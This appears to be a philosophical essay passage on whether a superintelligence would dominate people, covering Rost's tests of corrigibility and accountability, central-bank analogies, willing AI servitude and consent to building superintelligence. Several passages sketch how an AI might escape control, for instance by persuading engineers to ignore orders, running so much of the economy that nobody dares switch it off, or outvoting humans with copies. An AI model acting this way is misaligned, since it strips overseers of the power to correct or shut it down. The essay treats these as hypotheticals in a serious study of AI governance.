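Children would still need care, and the machine might be better than their parents at keeping them healthy and teaching them to read. Gheaus's ideal gives power over a child to whoever would best serve the child's interests. Taken literally, it could put every baby in the machine's care. But she would have reason to object, because she thinks children need affectionate human beings, not robots, to make decisions for them, and because she opposes monopolies of care. A carer that could overrule every parent, teacher, godparent and court would have a more complete monopoly than any family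 has had.

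## Whether the arguments reach artificial entities

A machine that could overrule every parent and court would have more power than any slaveholder, but republicans would call it a dominator only if it were an agent and its power were uncontrolled. If people controlled it, they would escape its domination, but they might be wronging the machine.

### Whether only agents can dominate

Republican theorists hold that only agents dominate, because they regard a claim of domination as a complaint against somebody. Lovett writes that "to be dominated is to have a master" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). A farmer may be as vulnerable to hail as a tenant is to his landlord, but nobody decides whether the hail falls, so the farmer has no one to resent or plead with.

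Others think that social systems can dominate people too. In 1886 a writer in the *Journal of United Labor* complained that a worker without land or tools "cannot produce without giving himself a boss, or master". A man still looking for work has no boss, so no particular person dominates him, but he must find one or go hungry. Republicans reply that the bosses do the dominating and property law only gives them the power to do it. This reply works for the job-seeker, who will soon have a boss. It works less well for another case that Dorothea Gädeke's view covers, in which a woman avoids every relationship that would put a man in charge of her. She still lives among people who have decided, without consulting her, what a woman is and what she must do.

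The dispute matters here because a powerful machine might not be an agent. Muldoon and Raekstad (2022), in *Algorithmic domination in the gig economy*, recall Gwilym David Blunt's imaginary legislator, who sets up automata to run an oppressive regime and dies soon afterwards. If only agents can dominate, the domination ends when he dies, even though the automata go on arresting the same people for the same offences. A republican could say that his death changes something, because he might have invented a new offence on a whim and the automata never will. But it also leaves nobody who can repeal the old offences. Muldoon and Raekstad call the situation domination, though they take no official side on whether only agents can dominate. Anyone who insists that only agents can dominate should at least concede that the subjects still have a complaint about as serious as before.

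An entity doesn't have to be conscious to be an agent. Republicans count companies and states as agents, and few people think a company feels anything. A thermostat hardly qualifies, but a system that makes a plan and tries another when the first fails is a much better candidate. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (2026) that AI systems are taking on longer tasks with more autonomy. A superintelligence that formed its own view of human interests and acted on it would clearly be an agent, although Kolodny could still exclude it because he is concerned only with inferiority to natural persons.

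Simpler software might even make people freer. Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, argue that automating decisions which officials now make at their discretion would reduce domination and hierarchy. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, summarises their reasons: an algorithm has no will of its own, it leaves less to anyone's discretion, and hunger or pride can't affect its judgement. A woman applying for a benefit would no longer depend on a clerk's mood, though she might depend on whoever wrote the program. Sparks and Jayaram accept this, and say that if a bank lets an algorithm decide who gets a loan, customers must be able to challenge the decision, or the bank will be imposing its own will through the algorithm.

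### Domination through a tool

Drivers and couriers for companies such as Uber and Deliveroo take most of their instructions from an app. Muldoon and Raekstad cite a 2016 study by Rosenblat and Stark, which found that Uber's app showed drivers a passenger's average rating but not the destination, so a driver could not tell whether a trip would leave her miles from home. Pay changes from minute to minute, and algorithms have closed workers' accounts without warning or a right of appeal. A human supervisor might treat people just as badly, but he gets tired, can watch only a few at once, and sometimes makes allowances.

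Muldoon and Raekstad nevertheless say that the bosses, not the app, dominate these workers. They would say so even if the system needed no human intervention, because the bosses chose to install it and choose to keep it running. Similar software can serve workers who have no such bosses. In CoopCycle, a European federation of delivery co-operatives, the couriers own the businesses and can decide together how long a delivery should take.

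*Freedom under algorithms* (2025) treats the software itself as the other party, a "non-social agent". It says that workers learn to predict a human manager by dealing with him, and lose this ability when software takes over. It compares them to a diner who always orders the healthiest dish but gets something at random. She can choose, but her choices don't get her what she wants. This is a real loss, but it would be the same if the kitchen were merely incompetent, so the outcome view can explain it without mentioning domination.

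Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, extend the point about bosses to anyone who decides what an AI will refuse to do. Suppose a shopping assistant won't buy meat because its designers object to eating animals. Steingrüber and Baum say that if this coerces the user, the designers are coercing her through the assistant, much as an abusive partner can coerce someone by limiting what she can do with her bank account. But they don't think it coerces her if she can easily use another assistant or walk to the butcher's, just as a vegan supermarket doesn't force anyone to be vegan. The designers would be coercing her if their assistant had become the only practical way to shop.

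Steingrüber and Baum ask what an assistant's designers prevent its user from doing now, whereas Hamilton considers what a company could do later. For Hamilton, even if the assistant buys whatever the user likes, the company dominates her if it can suddenly change the rules and she has no alternative. Hamilton's examples are mostly about social media. Before an important election in Turkey, Elon Musk agreed to the political leadership's demands to censor some content on X, and the Turks who lost access to that content had no say in his decision. Hamilton gives two replies to the suggestion that they could stop using such platforms. Avoiding the large technology companies altogether would mean almost disconnecting from the internet, and a person who did so would still live under politicians whom other users had elected.

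Hamilton is less convincing when he says that an advertising algorithm dominates a man who shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window so that ads on his other devices won't spoil the surprise. Interference has to be intentional, and nobody is trying to worsen the man's options. He is more like someone hiding a present from a curious dog, which could spoil the surprise without meaning to.

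When an AI is only a tool, the power gap lies between the people who direct it and everyone else, and the usual remedies are available. Hamilton takes three from Pettit: protecting the weaker party, regulating the stronger one, and giving the weaker one resources of its own. A choice of assistants from several companies would partly achieve all three, provided the companies didn't all impose the same rules. These remedies work only if someone can still make the AI's owners obey the law, which might not be possible if the owner is a ruler with an obedient superintelligence.

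### Six tests of authority

If the superintelligence is itself the agent, the question is whether people could control it. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, imagines that governments give a superintelligence a limited job, such as checking that countries keep to a treaty. To make the case as easy as he can, he assumes that a constitution confines the system to that job, that human institutions may suspend or dissolve it, that its mandate lapses unless they renew it, and that it at least tries to do what they ask. He tries each of six tests of legitimate authority on a human institution or an existing piece of software before applying it to the superintelligence.

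| Test | What it asks | Existing example | Rost's verdict on the superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can people assess the reasons for its decisions? | Software that predicts reoffending | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Accountability | Must it explain itself, and can anyone penalise it? | Central banks | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Roman dictators | Depends on technical progress |
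| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest what it does? | European Commission | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels of government can't? | National parliaments' right to object to draft EU laws | Fails, but better institutions might help |
| Resilience | Can everything else keep working if it breaks down? | Financial regulation after 2008 | Fails, but better institutions might help |

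Rost calls the four failures structural because they would persist however anyone built the system. Two of them are familiar problems. Legislatures would be tempted to hand the system more and more tasks because it did each one better, though a court might hold it to its original job. A breakdown would be catastrophic if everything relied on one system, but several systems could share the work and check one another.

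The failure of legitimacy is less familiar. In 2016 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed judges to use COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes, although its maker kept its workings secret. Publishing them would have solved that problem, but publishing a superintelligence's reasons would not help if no human could follow them. People might still judge it by its record, as they judge a surgeon. But Rost points out that the superintelligence could influence the measures they used, and might be the only one able to tell whether those measures captured anything people cared about.

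He also argues that safeguards that normally work separately would fail together. A central bank publishes its minutes and answers questions from legislators, and politicians can replace its leaders. Suppose each of these checks misses one abuse in ten. If they fail independently, only one abuse in a thousand gets past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). Suppose instead that all three depend on whether the overseers understand what the institution has done, and that the overseers misunderstand one abuse in ten. Then one in ten gets past every check, a hundred times as many.

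A sceptic will object that a ruler whom nobody can understand was bound to fail tests drawn from democratic theory. Rost replies that he hasn't rigged the tests, because they give mixed results for existing institutions. Those results show that the tests can distinguish between human institutions, but someone who holds the outcome view can still deny that people must be able to follow a ruler's reasons. Rost's claim that non-domination needs new theory is also a little too strong. Pettit's theory already clearly implies that people who can't check a superintelligence are under its domination, though it offers no remedy.

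### Why a legislature can control a central bank

The usual republican remedy for a dominating institution is to reform it by replacing its officials, narrowing their mandate or giving someone the power to overrule them. Rost writes that this remedy "loses its target" when the domination comes from "the capability gap itself".

Central banks show why people can normally control experts who know more than they do. Most legislators know far less about monetary policy than the people who run the bank, but the bank has an inflation target, and anyone can see whether prices have risen faster than that. Economists outside the bank can explain to legislators where it went wrong. And the governor can set interest rates only because her staff, the commercial banks and the courts treat her decisions as binding. They stop doing so on the day she is dismissed, so she loses her power even though she keeps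 her expertise.

A superintelligence that could defend its own computers and run its own factories would not depend on others for its power, so dismissing it would have no effect unless it chose to comply. Replacing it with an equally capable system would leave people with the same problem, and narrowing its mandate would constrain it only if somebody could enforce the new limits.

Rost thinks control depends on "cognitive comparability", a rough parity between the minds of rulers and ruled. The central bank example suggests that this isn't quite the right condition, because a legislature can control the bank without understanding economics as well as the bank does, so long as it has advisers it can trust and the bank can't act without other people's help. Similarly, an army is stronger than a parliament whether or not the generals are cleverer than the politicians. One thing that keeps the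 generals obedient is that their soldiers might refuse to march on the capital. A superintelligence made up of a million identical copies might have no copies that would refuse.

A very able system is still harder to control, because it could find ways around its dependence on people. It might persuade its engineers to ignore an order, or run so much of the economy that nobody would dare to switch it off. But a gap in ability matters here only to the extent that it produces a gap in power.

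Rome's dictators are a less comforting precedent than central bankers. In an emergency, the Senate could give one man full authority for up to six months. In 458 BC Cincinnatus won his war and resigned after sixteen days. Rost attributes such restraint partly to the community around the dictator, which expected him to step down and could punish him if he refused. Pettit would say that if Cincinnatus resigned only because he was a good man, the Romans had been at his mercy until he did.

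Rost sees three obvious ways to make a superintelligence accept correction. It might want to be corrected, which leaves people with the original problem of giving it the right values. Its design might prevent it from resisting, but nobody has shown how to do this for such a capable system. Or it might be too weak to resist, in which case it isn't the entity he set out to discuss. He adds that it might conclude for itself that people will trust it only if they can correct it. On Pettit's view, accepting correction for that reason would be another form of goodwill, since the superintelligence could change its mind. For existing systems, AISI has drawn on 25 expert interviews to examine how well today's oversight would withstand advances in AI's abilities, and what could make it deteriorate.

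### Whether willing obedience wrongs the machine

A superintelligence would be most convenient if it wanted to obey. Adam Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks there is a moral reason against making one like this if it has moral status, meaning that it matters morally for its own sake. In *Against Willing Servitude* (2024) he considers AI servants about as sophisticated as human beings, and describes them as favourably as possible. They enjoy their work, nobody asks them to do anything immoral, and they may leave whenever they like. They have wanted to serve people ever since they came into existence, and want nothing else.

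Bales argues that people who design artificial entities to be willing servants impair those entities' autonomy, or capacity to govern themselves. He assumes that autonomy depends partly on how a person came by her desires. He takes an example from Alfred Mele, in which Beth is thriving but not very hard-working. Her dean hypnotises her until her mind matches that of her industrious colleague Ann. Ann and Beth now want the same things for the same reasons, but only Ann seems to be living her own life.

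Bales objects both to what the servants want and to why they want it. An AI servant wants to vacuum only because someone else wants a clean floor, so its desires depend on another person's. Bales compares it to a wife, described by the philosopher Thomas Hill, who buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants to see. Unlike her, the servant has no wishes of its own, because its makers shaped its mind for their own use. Bales thinks this shows a lack of respect for it as an agent.

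Labradors seem to be a counterexample, since people bred them to enjoy fetching things. Bales replies that a labrador also wants many things it wasn't bred to want, and often wants to keep fetching long after its owner wants to stop. He adds that respecting a dog's limited agency probably requires less than respecting a person's.

A harder objection is that the servant has nothing to complain about, because it has a happy life and would not otherwise exist. Bales answers that an act can be wrong without leaving anyone worse off. A husband shouldn't switch his wife's restaurant order to a healthier dish while she is in the restroom, even if the change does her no harm. Gregory Kavka described a couple who have a child only to sell it into slavery, which is wrong even if the child's life is better than never existing.

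These examples don't quite match the willing servant, who never had a wish that someone could override. The wife had already ordered something else, and the child will grow up wanting things that its owner denies it. A closer comparison would be a couple who could choose an embryo certain to grow into a cheerful adult whose only wish was to do their housework. Many people would be appalled if they chose it for that reason, though the child would not otherwise have existed and would never want anything else. That reaction supports Bales, but perhaps not for a machine whose mind is very unlike a human one, and he admits he may be treating AIs too much like people. He concludes only that there are strong pro tanto reasons against making such servants.

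### Whether the gap can be innocent in both directions

The republican argument doesn't depend on the weaker party being human, so republicans can't dismiss concerns about human power over AI. If an AI has moral status and people can switch it off whenever they like, they have uncontrolled power over it. If the AI could also kill them before they reached the switch, each side would be at the other's mercy, like the two equally fast gunslingers, and neither side's power would cancel the other's.

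Who could have a complaint depends on what sort of entity it is.

| Kind of entity | If people control it | If nobody can control it |
|---|---|---|
| Not an agent | The people who direct it may dominate others | It may endanger people, but on the agents-only view it does not dominate them |
| An agent without moral status | The people who direct it may dominate others | It dominates people |
| An agent with moral status | The people who direct it may dominate others, and the entity too | It dominates people |

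The easiest way to avoid wronging either side would be to build only entities without moral status. Making them obey would not wrong them, and people would have to worry only about who gave the orders. But Bales points out that no one understands what gives a being moral status well enough to be confident that a very sophisticated AI lacks it.

Suppose an artificial entity may have moral status, and its designers give it many interests of its own along with a settled willingness to stop when a court tells it to. If it could lose that willingness, people would be safe only until it did. If it could not, its designers would have compelled it to want to stop, according to a test that Bales takes from Mele. Under that test, makers compel a being when they give it a desire too deep for it ever to lose.

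Bales's own account suggests that this need not be a serious wrong. People arguably can't shed the desire for food or warmth, but they are still autonomous because they want many other things too. He allows that an AI could serve people to some extent without losing its autonomy. A scientist who pursues her own research but always obeys court orders is not a servant. So designers might be able to make an AI correctable without making it servile.

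It is less certain that this would free the people. The AI would still be strong enough to ignore the court, and would obey only because it could not want to disobey. Republicans would have to decide whether that inability is enough for freedom, as they would for Sparrow's machine with hard-wired kindness.

The AI would need protection as well. People could give it a right to appeal before being switched off, so that no one had the power to switch it off at will. But if only humans made the rules and sat as judges, it would be in a position like that of wives in a country where only men can vote. Giving it a vote would be fairer, though if each copy had one, the AI could outvote everyone else by copying itself.

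A smaller power gap would make both problems easier. If an AI were too weak to defeat the courts and the police, people could control it from outside, as they control one another, and its makers would not need to design it to want to obey.

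## Who is wronged when a weaker party creates a stronger one

The builders of an AI can decide how strong to make it, but nobody on Earth can decide how strong a visiting alien civilisation will be. Suppose a fleet of alien ships arrives. The aliens could destroy any city, and no army could harm them, but they are kind and do nothing. Now suppose instead that a company builds a superintelligence with the same abilities and the same good character, and it does nothing either.

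People live under the same power in the alien story and the machine story, and republicans would say that it dominates them equally in both. On the outcome view, neither story is objectionable if the powerful party is certain to be kind. But only in the machine story could someone have asked the people responsible beforehand to stop. People living under the machine can complain to the company that built it, while people living under the aliens can complain only to the aliens, who could leave.

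The company could be responsible even if it had not built the stronger party. Imagine an astronomer who discovers where powerful aliens live and secretly invites them to Earth. The aliens are partly responsible because they chose to come, but she has still put everyone on Earth under their power without asking.

Having grown a superintelligence rather than designed it would hardly excuse the people who made it. A man who breeds fighting dogs doesn't know how their brains work, but he is still to blame if he breeds one that he can't hold. Some people doubt, however, that humans would create a superintelligence in any important sense. In the comments on *The animals and humans analogy for AI risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader objects to the analogy because animals did not create humans. Another replies that, in the relevant sense, humans will not create the AIs that disempower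 them either, and contrasts such AIs with ordinary software. The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, similarly describes AI as grown rather than designed.

A harmless power gap doesn't become harmful because someone created it. But creating it is an act, and an act can be wrong even if the situation it produces is tolerable. Suppose a man secretly copies his neighbour's front-door key and gives the copy to an honest stranger, who leaves it in a drawer for forty years. The neighbour might forgive the stranger for having the key and still be angry with the man who copied it, because that man had no right to give it away.

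### Selling oneself and selling everyone else

A person can also choose to put himself in someone else's power. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill considered a man who sells himself into slavery. Mill usually wanted the law to let people make their own mistakes, but he thought it was right to treat this contract as void. He argued that the reason for leaving the man alone is to respect his liberty, and the sale would end all future use of it. The principle of freedom cannot require that he be "free not to be free", Mill wrote. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick disagreed and thought a free society would allow such sales, but neither he nor Mill thought the man could sell other people into slavery.

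An engineer who builds an uncontrolled superintelligence puts himself and about eight billion other people under its power. If he and his friends took the machine to a distant planet and never came back, the only question would be Mill's, whether people may give up their own freedom. On Earth, he is more like a man who sells his village into slavery, and the fact that he will live there too is no defence.

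Suppose every adult in the world understood the proposal and voted for it without pressure. None of them could complain afterwards that they hadn't been asked. But Mill's worry would remain, and it would be harder to deal with than in his own example. A man who regrets signing a slave contract can walk away if a court refuses to enforce it, but no court could release people from a superintelligence stronger than every court. Unless people could withdraw their consent and make the machine stop, they would be in the same position as the twin who agreed to toss a coin for his freedom and lost.

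The vote would also exclude some of the people affected. Parents could vote on behalf of their young children, but the decision would still affect those children as adults, when their parents no longer have the authority to decide for them. People born later would have had no vote. Many of them might never have existed without the superintelligence, since it would change who met whom. But that would not excuse its makers, just as the couple who had a child to sell into slavery were not excused by the fact that the child would otherwise not have existed.

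Universal consent would therefore remove the wrong of imposing the machine on adults without their agreement, but on the republican view, their descendants would still have a complaint.

### The argument from consent

Nobody is planning such a vote. Rost reports that prominent researchers consider it an "impermissible imposition" to develop superintelligence without humanity's explicit consent, and cites two works. One is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. As its title suggests, the book is mainly about extinction, and people object to being killed whether or not anyone consulted them.

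Rost lists the other, Aguirre's essay, with the subtitle "ASI without humanity's consent is theft", but its real subtitle is about closing "the gates" to superintelligence, and most of its arguments concern war, social disruption and loss of control. The argument from consent takes up only a few lines. Aguirre writes that "humanity as a whole" should make such a momentous and irreversible decision, rather than companies and nations making it by default in a race. In a footnote he calls it "deeply wrong" that discussion of these systems has sidelined nearly everyone. He also allows that people might eventually choose to create something like "wise and powerful benefactors". So his complaint here is about who decides, and a proper collective decision could answer it.

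Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute, which published a statement against superintelligence in October 2025. More than 133,000 people had signed it by the time Rost wrote. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes the statement's demand for a prohibition until there is both broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable and "strong public buy-in". The second condition suggests that the signatories thought safety was not enough, although some may have wanted public support only as an extra safeguard.

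Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* calls building superintelligence without people's permission "a form of tyranny". It reports that in 2016 Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, said the company was planning a way for much of the world to elect representatives to a governance board. He explained that if he were an outsider, he would want to know why these people got to decide what happened to him. According to Truthdig, OpenAI never set up the elections.

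Truthdig cites a Glassdoor survey as evidence that the public would refuse. In the survey, the share of American employees with a favourable view of AI fell from 81% in 2019 to 43%. But someone who hates what AI has done to her job might still vote for a superintelligence that was certain to cure cancer, so asking about superintelligence itself would give better evidence. In the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, Aguirre says that developers never asked humanity whether their plans were acceptable, but that his institute did ask and people said no.

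Truthdig also compares AI companies to a fertiliser company whose boss announces that a new compound might explode and kill everyone in North America. The authorities would certainly stop him because of the risk of an explosion. If the compound were known to be harmless, nobody would demand a continental vote on it, so the need for consent looks like a consequence of the danger. In the case of the copied key, however, the neighbour has a complaint even if the key goes to someone harmless, because he already has a right to decide who can enter his house. The argument from consent is independent of outcomes only if people have a similar right to decide who gets power over them.

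The main reply is that major technologies are not normally introduced with humanity's permission. Printing, electricity and the internet changed nearly everyone's life without a worldwide vote, and a rule requiring unanimous consent would have let one person block them all. Some people add that the public has consented to AI by using it. This second reply is weak because people can use a service, such as a bus, without agreeing to let the company that provides it govern them.

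Electricity is a better comparison, but it did not put everyone under one agent's uncontrolled power, since governments can regulate the companies that supply it. Nuclear weapons are a closer precedent. A few governments acquired the ability to destroy other countries without asking them, and many people think those countries have a complaint.

Supporters of the consent argument can also drop the requirement of unanimity. Daily Maverick's *When did the rest of us consent to AI?* calls for a referendum on technologies that affect all of humanity. A majority vote is a good way to settle a question that people can reopen later. If 60% of voters choose a higher tax, the other 40% can try to repeal it. Few democrats think the same 60% may abolish elections, because then the minority could never win. Creating a superintelligence that nobody could control would be more like abolishing elections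 than raising a tax. The most defensible version of the argument is therefore that nobody, not even a majority, may put other people under a power that they can never remove. This version depends more on the republican objection to uncontrolled power than on consent.

Refusing to build a superintelligence also has victims. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) calls the proposed ban potentially dangerous, and Aguirre himself admits that curing every disease would take longer without superintelligence, which he calls a real cost. A woman dying of one of those diseases has not consented to wait. One can answer that a ban takes away nothing she already has, while building the machine would take away everyone's share in governing themselves. But if the wrong of creating a superintelligence is only pro tanto, enough lives like hers could outweigh it.

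### Successors who outgrow their makers

Robin Hanson, an economist who used to do AI research, thinks it counts strongly in a superintelligence's favour that humans would have created it. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), an essay for the magazine Quillette, he argues that AIs will be our descendants, because people are passing on to them human tendencies such as love, laughter, art, law and curiosity. He doesn't see them as rivals from somewhere else, though he writes that people have begun to fear AI as they would an invasion by hostile aliens. He thinks it doesn't matter that AIs won't carry our DNA, because most human inheritance has been cultural for at least ten thousand years.

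Every generation has had successors who became more powerful than it. A woman of eighty depends on people in their forties who run the hospitals, command the army and decide how much pension she gets. Her generation created these people, and she could not stop them by force. Yet no one thinks she wronged her friends by having children. If creating a more powerful party were wrong because of the power gap itself, having children would often be wrong.

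Hanson compares stopping AI to forbidding people to leave Earth on the grounds that people in space would eventually outnumber those on Earth, and might even kill them all. Hanson thinks such a ban would be a mistake because there are no space people yet, and so no rivals to take sides against. That is a good answer to someone who simply dislikes the idea of space people, but a less good one if the first colony will be able to drop asteroids on Earth with impunity. People staying on Earth would then have reason to want some control over the colony before it is founded, without being hostile to anybody.

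He also says that natural selection favours people who support their descendants, even very different ones. This may be true, but it doesn't show what is right, because natural selection would also favour a man who fathered a thousand children and looked after none of them.

In a 2012 comment on *Intelligence Explosion*, a paper by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon about the dangers of AI, Hanson replaced the words for AI in one passage with "descendants", turning it into a warning that descendants might be superior to us in manufacturing, science and strategy, and might destroy what we value. He concluded that Muehlhauser and Salamon's real worry was that the world is changing faster. When change speeds up, people live to see stronger successors whose values they dislike. Hanson called people who try to prevent this by fixing their successors' values "value totalitarians".

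The online commenter replied that one could also call a nuclear weapon or a computer virus our child, and that would not be a reason to treat it like one. Hanson needs to show that AIs would resemble children in the respects that matter, and there are several ways they might not.

Children take twenty years to grow up, which gives their parents time to teach them and adjust. A superintelligence might outgrow its makers in months. That speed makes mistakes more likely and harder to correct, so it matters a lot on the outcome view. It matters less to a republican, because even if the machine took three centuries to escape human control, the people alive at the end would still have a master.

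Successors who arrive after people are dead can't dominate them. But ordinary generations overlap too, so overlap alone can't be the whole difference between them and a superintelligence. A superintelligence's overlap with people would be unusually long. An eighty-year-old had her turn at running things at forty, but someone born under a permanent superintelligence would never have one.

**Shared institutions.** The eighty-year-old's vote counts as much as a forty-year-old's. She can sue her son if he empties her bank account, and he will have to obey the court. Aguirre compares a person trying to control a superintelligence to a fern trying to control General Motors. He thinks the fern would not control the company even if the bylaws required it to do what the fern wanted. The gap between a person and her grandchildren is never that large.

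**Equality among the successors.** The son has to obey the court because other people's sons and daughters will make him. Younger people are roughly equal to one another and would find it hard to combine against the old, especially as most of them are fond of their own parents. They also expect to be old one day, which gives them a selfish reason to keep the rules that protect old people. A single superintelligence would have no equals to restrain it, and it would not expect to grow old and need such rules itself.

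The last two differences, both about checks on power, best explain why we don't object to having children. Much of Hanson's argument is consistent with this. If there were many AIs, roughly equal to one another and living under the same laws as people, humans might be like pensioners in a country run by the young. That would be safer if the AIs could not easily combine against humans, and if humans kept enough influence over the courts to enforce their rights. Hanson's argument is therefore a good objection to the view that creating anyone more powerful than oneself is wrong, but it does not show that one may create a single agent that nobody can check.

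People also disagree about what the successors would value. Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars* paraphrases a conversation between Hanson and the AI researcher Katja Grace, who worries that AIs might want only to make a profit. Hanson points out that people already want profit. Grace replies that they want it as a means, and that they really want other people to like them. If she is right, a future full of such AIs might be a poor one, but this would be equally true if they had no power over anybody and simply outlived us.

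### No longer the main characters

Parents usually hope their children will do more than they did, but Yudkowsky doubts that people would feel the same about a superintelligence. In *Amputation of Destiny* (2008), he discusses the Culture, the civilisation in Iain M. Banks's science-fiction novels. Its human citizens are healthy and free, live for about four hundred years and have everything they need. Vastly intelligent machines called Minds look after them and run their ships and cities.

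Yudkowsky thinks the trouble with the Culture is the Minds, and illustrates this with C. S. Lewis's Narnia. Four children help the lion Aslan defeat the White Witch, but Aslan could have done it without them, so they are "just along for the ride". Yudkowsky then asks readers to imagine the Culture's technology, wealth, long lives and freedom without any Minds to take over the role of main character, and asks whether they wouldn't prefer that if they could have either.

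He objects to putting Minds on the same playing field as people who still have human emotions. Anyone who did that on his own authority would "amputate someone else's destiny". He isn't against great minds in general. He believes there are probably vast numbers of them elsewhere in the universe, which doesn't bother him, and he would like people to grow gradually into Minds themselves.

Banks's readers have made several replies. One argued that Yudkowsky's alternative would only postpone the problem, because among six billion people somebody would want to become a Mind immediately and would then overshadow everyone else. The reader also found it morally odd to hold one person back because the others weren't ready. This is a good point, since Mozart overshadowed many composers without wronging them.

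Another reader thought people needed the Minds to protect them from one another, since ambitious conquerors had destroyed so many civilisations. The reader also thought the Minds might need people, because even a country that is worse at making everything can be worth trading with. Someone else answered with an example in which a Mind can make 1,000 widgets or 2,000 gadgets, and a human can make one of either. Together they can make 501 widgets and 1,000 gadgets. But if the materials that support the human could support a second Mind instead, the two Minds could make 1,000 widgets and 2,000 gadgets, so only the Minds' kindness would keep the human safe.

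Yudkowsky compares two worlds in which people have the same wealth, health and freedom, but the worlds also differ in whether the Minds or people make the important decisions. If a Mind existed but never did anything, people would still write their own laws and cure their own diseases. Narnia's children would have won their own war if Aslan had stayed away, even if they later wondered why he hadn't helped. So Yudkowsky gives a reason to object to a superintelligence that does everything for people, but not to power that it never uses.

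Even then, Yudkowsky's point fits the outcome view, because having important things to do is part of a good life. He himself suggests that people with different emotions might not feel overshadowed. Computers have played better chess than any human for decades, and people still enjoy the game. He would answer that a game has no lasting consequences, and fewer people would indeed spend ten years looking for a cancer drug if they knew a machine could find it in an hour.

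### Beings who matter more than people

In a 2013 article, *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?*, the philosopher Nicholas Agar argued against creating "post-persons", beings with a higher moral status than humans. People test drugs on mice before giving them to humans because they think humans matter more, and Agar argued that post-persons could stand above humans in the same way. A stone has no moral status, a mouse has some and a person has more, and he saw no good reason to think the series stops with us. If post-persons existed, it might be permissible to sacrifice ordinary people for their sake. We owe nothing to beings who don't exist yet, so we do no wrong by never creating them, and Agar concluded that we should avoid the risk.

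If it really were permissible for post-persons to sacrifice someone, he would have no complaint against them, only against whoever created them. Similarly, if a landlord moves a very sick man into a shared house with one bathroom, and the man needs it at all hours, the other tenants can blame the landlord but not the sick man.

Agar was arguing against Allen Buchanan, who held in *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009) that personhood is a threshold. For Buchanan, anyone who can respond to reasons and answer for their actions is a person, and all persons have the same moral status, however much better some of them reason. Similarly, a racing driver has no more right to use the road than anyone else with a licence. On this view, a superintelligence that reasoned far better than any human would have, at most, the same moral status as any other person.

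Agar replied that there might be another threshold above ours, which we might be no better able to describe than a mouse is to describe personhood. Nobody can rule this out, but a series of three cases is weak evidence for a fourth. Even if post-persons were possible, people might keep their right not to be sacrificed. Mice are a poor guide here because most people think mice never had such a right.

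Agar's reason is mostly about outcomes, since he fears that people will lose their lives or other things they value. If post-persons never needed to sacrifice anyone, little of his reason would remain. If people rank below any possible post-person, they always have, so creating one would not lower them, even though someone might say it had still made them liable to sacrifice.

The argument also does not depend on a power gap. A post-person might be so frail that a child could kill it, and a machine that could defeat everyone but felt nothing might have no moral status. Power matters if a strong being wrongly believes that it has a higher moral status than people, because it can then act on that belief.
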